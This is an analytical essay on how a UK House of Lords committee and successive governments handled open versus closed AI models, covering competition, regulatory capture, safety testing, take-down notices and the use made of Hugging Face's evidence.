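Attackers are using open models, though not only open ones. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not a new kind of attack, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

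This gives some support to both sides. Hogarth's worry about proliferation was justified, since attackers now have models that nobody can withdraw. The illicit resale of access shows that keeping a model on the developer's servers does not prevent misuse, although the developer can close an account once it discovers the abuse. The agency's findings do not establish how many of the attacks would have failed without open models, which a government would need to know before restricting them.

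### Whether open release prevents market concentration

Brooks made the fullest case that open models help competition. He told the committee that OpenAI had spent about $100 million on developing GPT-4, which few companies could afford. With an open model, a small business could build on work that someone else had paid for. Stability AI had fine-tuned Llama 2 within days of its release, and for a time its version was the best-performing open language model. The government of Abu Dhabi had funded another open model that rivalled GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Businesses and public bodies could also run these models themselves and keep their data.

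He feared a repeat of the past 20 years, which had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". He wanted the government to make competition and open innovation in AI an explicit policy aim, and to fund more than the most advanced models. He said France had directed €40 million to open-source development.

Lawrence said that open-source software had allowed Google to compete with Microsoft in the early years of the internet. He thought large technology companies now preferred closed systems because they did not want newcomers to disrupt them in turn. He worried about whether organisations such as a car parts manufacturer in Rotherham or the NHS would have access to the technology, and said that if large companies controlled it, the result would be "autocracy by the back door". He also saw a serious danger of regulatory capture, in which rules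 come to serve the firms they govern, but accepted that malicious users were a real concern.

Google's later dominance complicates his example. Open software helped Google enter the market as a challenger but did not stop it from becoming the "one search engine" in Brooks's list.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the strongest charge of regulatory capture. In a passage quoted in the committee's report, it warned against letting large AI companies form a "government-protected cartel" because of "speculative claims of AI risk". As an investor in start-ups, the firm has an obvious reason to want few barriers to entry. In its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, it also argued that open source frees academics from the restrictions of proprietary tools, but acknowledged that advanced models need substantial computing resources.

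Those resources limit what open release can do for competition. Epoch, a research group, estimated in evidence to the committee that within three years a leading model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion to develop. A company that builds on an open model avoids this expense, but it depends on another organisation being willing to pay for the model and then release it, as Stability AI's success with Llama 2 depended on Meta. Draief, who favoured open models, told the committee that large companies had recently become more secretive as competition between them increased.

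Companies may also gain power by publishing their models. Hogarth, who said he had "real scar tissue around monopolies" after suing Ticketmaster over anti-competitive behaviour, cited Android, the phone software that Google had opened to catch up with Apple. He thought Meta and Stability AI had business strategies of their own. OpenUK, which had been Meta's partner in releasing Llama 2, noted that the model's licence included commercial restrictions. It warned that a company that sets such terms may end up with long-term control over the businesses that build on its model.

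The Competition and Markets Authority concluded that a healthy market would need both open and closed models "pushing at the frontier". This fits the evidence better than the claim that openness alone prevents concentration, because a closed developer has more reason to keep its prices down if customers can switch to a good open model, and an open model's terms matter less if customers have other choices.

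Since then, DeepSeek and Moonshot have published large open models from China, so the supply no longer depends on a few American companies. Many companies use Hugging Face's platform, although this doesn't show how much of their work they do with open models. But many of the people who run open models use Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia has agreed to buy the platform. Open release has given customers more choice of models, but not of chips or of places where developers find models.

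Witnesses also disagreed about whether compulsory tests would strengthen the largest firms. Draief supported testing but warned that if it became too onerous, only the few companies able to pay for it would remain. He wanted the government to consider what the tests would cost, who would carry them out and who would be responsible once other businesses had altered a model.

McDermid thought that testing could increase competition. When the chair asked him whether it would protect established companies, he cited the NCAP crash-test ratings, which car makers compete to improve. He expected developers to compete for better results too if independent testers published them on a scale that customers could understand. A small company could then prove that its model was safe to buyers who had never heard of the company.

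The comparison depends on how the government uses the results. A poor NCAP rating may reduce a manufacturer's sales, but it does not by itself make the car illegal to sell, whereas Lord Hall had asked about tests that developers would have to undergo before release. Crash testers also use an agreed method on a finished car. Koshiyama said it was fairly easy to decide what to measure in an AI system but extremely difficult to agree on what result was acceptable. A business may also fine-tune an open model after someone has tested it. Published ratings would probably help small developers if the public paid for the tests. If each developer had to pay for the tests and reach a pass mark, this could have the effect that Draief feared.

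Microsoft and Meta disagreed about stricter regulation through licensing. Microsoft's Larter said the government should license the development of models more capable than those of 2023, and the operation of the computing centres used to train and run them. Developers would have to test their models thoroughly, deal with the risks they found and protect the models from theft. Meta's Sherman replied that the two companies could cope with licensing but smaller ones would struggle, which would limit competition. He preferred to have developers assess their own models against agreed standards and keep records for a regulator to check. Baroness Harding compared this to the auditing of company accounts.

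Sherman's objection is less persuasive for the models Larter had in mind, because a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can probably afford to apply for a licence. The requirement to prevent theft is a greater obstacle to open release, because a developer cannot guard weights it has published. A licence with that condition would rule out open models above the threshold, however well they performed in the tests.

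## How the committee and the government treated open models

Ben Brooks of Stability AI had asked ministers to make "open innovation and competition in AI" an explicit policy objective. In its report of 2 February 2024, the committee adopted only the competition part of this proposal. It told ministers to promote market competition without favouring either open or closed models, and asked them to make sure that regulation did not stifle "low-risk open access model providers".

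The committee did not explain how to identify a low-risk provider. A developer's record is only partial evidence of risk, because a model that is harmless when published may become less safe after someone else fine-tunes it.

### A mixed market with a security risk

The committee thought the UK would benefit most from a combination of open and closed models, because of the country's "particular strengths in mid-tier businesses". Many smaller companies could experiment with open models while a few firms, such as Google DeepMind, worked on the most advanced ones. The figures in the committee's report fit this explanation loosely, since of about 3,170 AI companies in the UK, 60% were micro-businesses, 28% were small and only 8% were medium-sized. But very small companies have even more reason to want a model that somebody else has paid for, so the committee's conclusion has more support than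 its point about mid-tier businesses provides.

The committee also saw dangers in a market made up mostly of closed models. Businesses might rely too heavily on a few suppliers, and a fault in one supplier's model could affect all its customers at once.

On security, the committee was worried about how cheaply people could customise open models. It noted that some could "be trained in just 6 hours" for a few hundred dollars, and gave the example of Koala, a chatbot that researchers at Berkeley had made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA. That price covered only the fine-tuning, and Meta had spent far more building LLaMA. The example supports the concern about misuse, since an attacker can also start from someone else's model, but it is weak evidence that anyone can cheaply build a powerful model from nothing.

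The committee concluded that highly capable open models posed a "credible security risk", but that banning them entirely would be "disproportionate and likely ineffective". Closed models were not perfectly secure either, because hackers, spies or disgruntled employees could leak them. The committee gave the AI Safety Institute three jobs: to find ways of tracking models after release, to standardise what developers document, and to review how far it was safe to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model. That review could still lead to restrictions, because it might find that developers should keep particular models closed.

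The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, had taken a similar view in his evidence. He said the government would be "very much in favour" of open models if they could be frozen as they were in late 2023, but he worried about what the next generation might allow malicious users to do.

### Compulsory tests and take-down notices

The committee wanted the government to develop mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. The leading developers had already promised to let the government test their models, but the committee thought relying on such promises in the long term would be naive. OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive the previous November, so the people who made a promise could be gone within days. The government also had no testing agreements with Chinese firms, which the committee expected to produce very capable models.

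Deciding which models to test would be difficult. The committee considered size, computing power, cost and capability, and thought capability was probably the best measure but also the hardest to apply. Its list did not include popularity, which Hugging Face had suggested as one basis for regulation. The committee said it was "imperative" that the tests did not create undue barriers for developers, particularly those who publish open models.

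Alongside the tests, the committee wanted clear powers to make developers follow safety recommendations, to suspend a release, to order a recall and to issue take-down notices when there was a credible threat to public safety. These powers would almost certainly need an Act of Parliament, but the committee also advised against "extensive primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs" because the technology was too new. A short, narrow Act would fit both positions, but the committee did not say what such an Act would contain.

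A recall order would go to the developer, while a take-down notice would go to the website hosting the model, often Hugging Face. Hugging Face would then have to delete the weights or block access to them, though it could do nothing about copies people had already downloaded.

Finding altered versions of a model would be harder than deleting the original. A host can detect exact copies by comparing files, but even a little fine-tuning changes the weights, so the files no longer match. Many people who upload a fine-tuned model name the one they started from, but someone trying to evade a take-down notice would not. The committee found that no central registry recorded where models came from, and that research into embedding identifying marks in them was at an early stage. Its take-down power therefore depended on the tracking methods it had asked the AI Safety Institute to develop.

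The committee did not say who would issue a notice, whether a notice would cover models derived from the one it named, or how a developer could appeal. Hugging Face had described itself as a US-based company with an office in London, so ministers would also have had to decide whether a British notice meant removing a model worldwide or only for users in the UK. Even so, the proposal was fairly mild for a host, because Hugging Face would have had to act when officials told it to, a much lighter duty than checking every upload or answering for the harm each one causes.

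Take-down notices could matter most for models from abroad. British officials have little power over a Chinese developer with no business in the UK, but they may have some over the platform that distributes its model.

### How the committee used Hugging Face's evidence

The committee's report includes a full diagram of Solaiman's release gradient, taken from her February 2023 paper. This is its most substantial use of any work by Hugging Face's staff. Solaiman placed each model according to its original release, which the committee did not explain. The diagram therefore shows GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion near the closed end, although anyone could download both by 2024. The committee made little use of the gradient's six levels afterwards. Its recommendations refer simply to "open access" models, so it is unclear whether a model with public weights but secret training data would count.

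The committee cited Solaiman's oral evidence twice. It quoted her accurately on "how difficult, and frankly impossible" it is to measure complex social issues, leaving out only her closing words, "in a technical system". The other citation, to her answer to Baroness Harding, is looser. The committee reported her as saying that openness gave better transparency and more opportunities for community-led improvements, but according to its transcript, that answer was about researchers who lacked the access they needed to study and improve models. She had talked about transparency two questions earlier, when she said that disclosure was the important part of openness. A closed developer can disclose a good deal about a model without releasing it, a point that is missing from the committee's summary. The argument that many people can find and fix faults came mainly from Moez Draief.

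Five footnotes cite the company's written evidence, and it supports them to varying degrees.

| Footnote | The committee's statement | What Hugging Face had written |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Developers may publish a model's parameters, which lets others fine-tune it easily | Release is a spectrum from closed to open; no mention of parameters, weights or fine-tuning |
| 46 | Open models tend to be cheaper and more accessible | Wider access helps research; no claim that open models cost less |
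| 233 | People are developing, releasing and customising capable open models faster | Nothing about the pace of development |
| 363 | A lack of continuing assessment carries risks, and grey areas dent business confidence | Tests have large gaps, and developers should manage risk throughout a model's life; nothing about business confidence |
| 370 | Standards might cover subjects from bias and data protection to watermarking and incident reporting | Bias, privacy and documentation need attention; nothing about watermarking or incident reporting |

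Most of these footnotes also cite other witnesses, who may have supplied the missing parts. For example, the footnote on cost also cites OpenUK, and the one on the pace of development also cites Meta and the Advertising Association. The committee may also have drawn on other documents that Hugging Face's submission referred to, including the company's comments to the US Department of Commerce. The statements themselves are plausible, but the footnotes are an unreliable guide to what Hugging Face told the committee. In the footnote on cost, the committee attributes to the company an economic argument that its evidence did not contain.

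In its passages on market power and regulatory capture, the committee relied on Stability AI, Neil Lawrence, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenUK and the Open Markets Institute, a US group that campaigns against monopolies. It did not cite Hugging Face there. Anyone who remembers Hugging Face's evidence as a warning about market concentration may be thinking of the committee's chapter on open models, where that warning came from others.

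The committee took up a mild form of one of Hugging Face's favourite measures, saying that a consistent approach to publishing key information on model cards "would also be helpful". It cited BT for the idea of a standard card, which BT wanted so that businesses would know how to use a model someone else had trained. It cited Hugging Face's website only to explain what a model card was.

### What ministers accepted

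Ministers agreed with much of the committee's reasoning about open models but adopted few of its specific proposals. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, signed the UK Government's first reply, *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024), on 17 April 2024, and Parliament published it on 2 May. Donelan (2024) accepted that open-source AI would have "an important role" in promoting competition and innovation, and said any future rules for highly capable models would be "nuanced, targeted and designed to avoid or minimise negative impacts" on valuable open-source work. This was close to what the committee wanted for low-risk developers, but it was easy to promise because no such rules existed yet.

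The committee also asked the government to explore a "sovereign" language model, which the UK would control and public services could use. Ministers replied that building one was unsuitable at that stage and might not be feasible. They said officials were working to improve open models for government use. An open model gives a department some of the independence the committee had in mind, but the department still depends on whoever trained it.

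Ministers did not adopt the competition objective as the committee had framed it. Donelan pointed to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which would give the Competition and Markets Authority new powers over firms with entrenched market power. The committee's chair, Stowell (2024), repeated the request in a letter on 2 May. She wanted officials to consider competition whenever they designed or reviewed an AI policy or standard, and to have people inside and outside government challenge their conclusions. Donelan replied on 16 May that promoting competition and innovation in digital markets was already a core objective of the government's Plan for Digital Regulation.

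That answer addressed only part of Stowell's concern. The bill, which became law later that month, helps the regulator deal with a firm that is already dominant, but Stowell was worried that the government's own safety rules might help to create one. Donelan did say that the government would consider the effect on competition before legislating, and that officials were talking to organisations including OpenUK, Mozilla and GitHub about protecting open-source developers. She did not name Hugging Face. UK Parliament published her letter on 23 May, the day after the prime minister called the general election that his party lost.

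The committee had more success with conflicts of interest than with the wider problem of regulatory capture. It had recommended that officials measure how new standards affected competition and invite systematic criticism of their plans. Donelan's first reply dealt only with how the AI Safety Institute handled its staff's conflicts of interest, and Stowell told her the reply was disappointing. In the Lords debate that November, however, Stowell welcomed the department's decision to publish the conflicts of interest of key senior figures. She was also pleased that ministers had acted on some of the committee's suggestions for a register of AI risks.

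Donelan accepted that "some binding measures will ultimately be required" beyond voluntary promises, but she set no date and did not commit the government to compulsory tests. She did not mention recall orders, take-down notices or model cards. The committee had wanted the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to examine the legal liability of everyone from the original developer to the final customer, including those who work with open models. Donelan said the government was already consulting legal experts. Their early findings were that businesses using AI could be responsible for risks they did not understand, while the law made it hard to hold developers to account. She did not say how this applied to open models, whose developers may have no contract or contact with the businesses that use them.

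### The debate of November 2024 and the promised bill

The committee's warnings about badly designed rules became more urgent because the new Labour government planned to legislate. Opening the debate on 21 November 2024, Stowell said ministers "must avoid policies that limit open-source AI development or exclude innovative smaller players". Committee members visiting San Francisco had heard both start-ups and large technology firms object to a Californian bill on the most advanced models. Stowell still wanted compulsory tests for the riskiest models, but she asked for an assurance that the government would not set the threshold so low that it covered too many businesses. These remarks appear in the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

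Lord Knight, a Labour peer who joined the committee after it finished the report, asked whether Britain had already missed its chance to build the largest models. He suggested that Britain might do better to build on existing models, open or closed, and use its own data to develop services for health, education and culture.

The science minister, Lord Vallance, gave Stowell most of the assurance she wanted on scope, according to the House of Lords record of his reply. He said new legislation would place binding requirements on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models and put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. It would concern future systems, and existing regulators would continue to deal with the use of AI in their own fields. Vallance did not mention open models.

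He also rejected compulsory safety tests, the committee's main proposal on testing. When peers asked about them, he said the voluntary arrangement, under which companies chose to work with the Institute, was "the correct one". He named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had given the Institute access to their models. All three kept their most advanced models closed. A voluntary arrangement also does little to help a government when a developer publishes a powerful model without first offering it for testing.

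A law covering only a handful of companies would have spared most developers on Hugging Face's platform, as the committee wanted. It might also have missed a small group that fine-tuned a powerful open model to remove its safeguards. The committee's take-down notices would have handled that case better, because they depended on how dangerous the model was and could apply to any publisher.

Vallance promised a consultation on the bill. A year later the government would not say when it would introduce the bill. The House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records the government's spokesperson telling peers on 17 November 2025, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill". So the testing, recall and take-down powers that the committee had recommended in February 2024 still did not exist. Ministers had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February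 2025, but this gave it no power to compel a developer.

The government moved faster on computing power. In its January 2025 response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, it accepted a recommendation to expand publicly controlled computing at least twentyfold. Hugging Face, the committee and many others had asked for more public computing.

Ministers also continued to support open-source tools in public services. In January 2026 a peer told the House of Lords that a group of AI fellows would spend a year building such tools in government, with $1 million from Meta. The committee had cited reports that technology firms funded US congressional staff as one sign of growing private influence on policy. Paying people to build tools is less sensitive than paying them to advise on legislation, but Meta had an interest in how the UK regulated open models.

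### The forecast about open models

The committee expected open models to proliferate over the next three years, a period now almost over, and to become more sophisticated as development and customisation grew cheaper. It thought they were unlikely to outperform the best closed models across a broad set of tests in that time, but expected them to attract people who did not need the most advanced models. Some of its evidence was thin. The committee supported the claim that open models lagged on broad tests by citing a discussion on Stack Exchange, a website where users answer each other's questions.

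The first part of the forecast has come true. Open models have multiplied, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot now release large ones. The second part is harder to judge because the answer depends on which tests are used. The committee noted that some smaller open models compared well with the largest models on a narrow range of abilities but tended to fall behind on a wider range.

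The size of any gap between open and closed models matters for safety as well as competition. If open models lag behind and testers find a dangerous ability in a new closed model, governments have some time to prepare hospitals or banks for attacks before an open model acquires it. But an overall score combines many skills, and open models may be much closer to the best closed ones in some skills than in others. A government worried about biological weapons would need to know the gap in that field.
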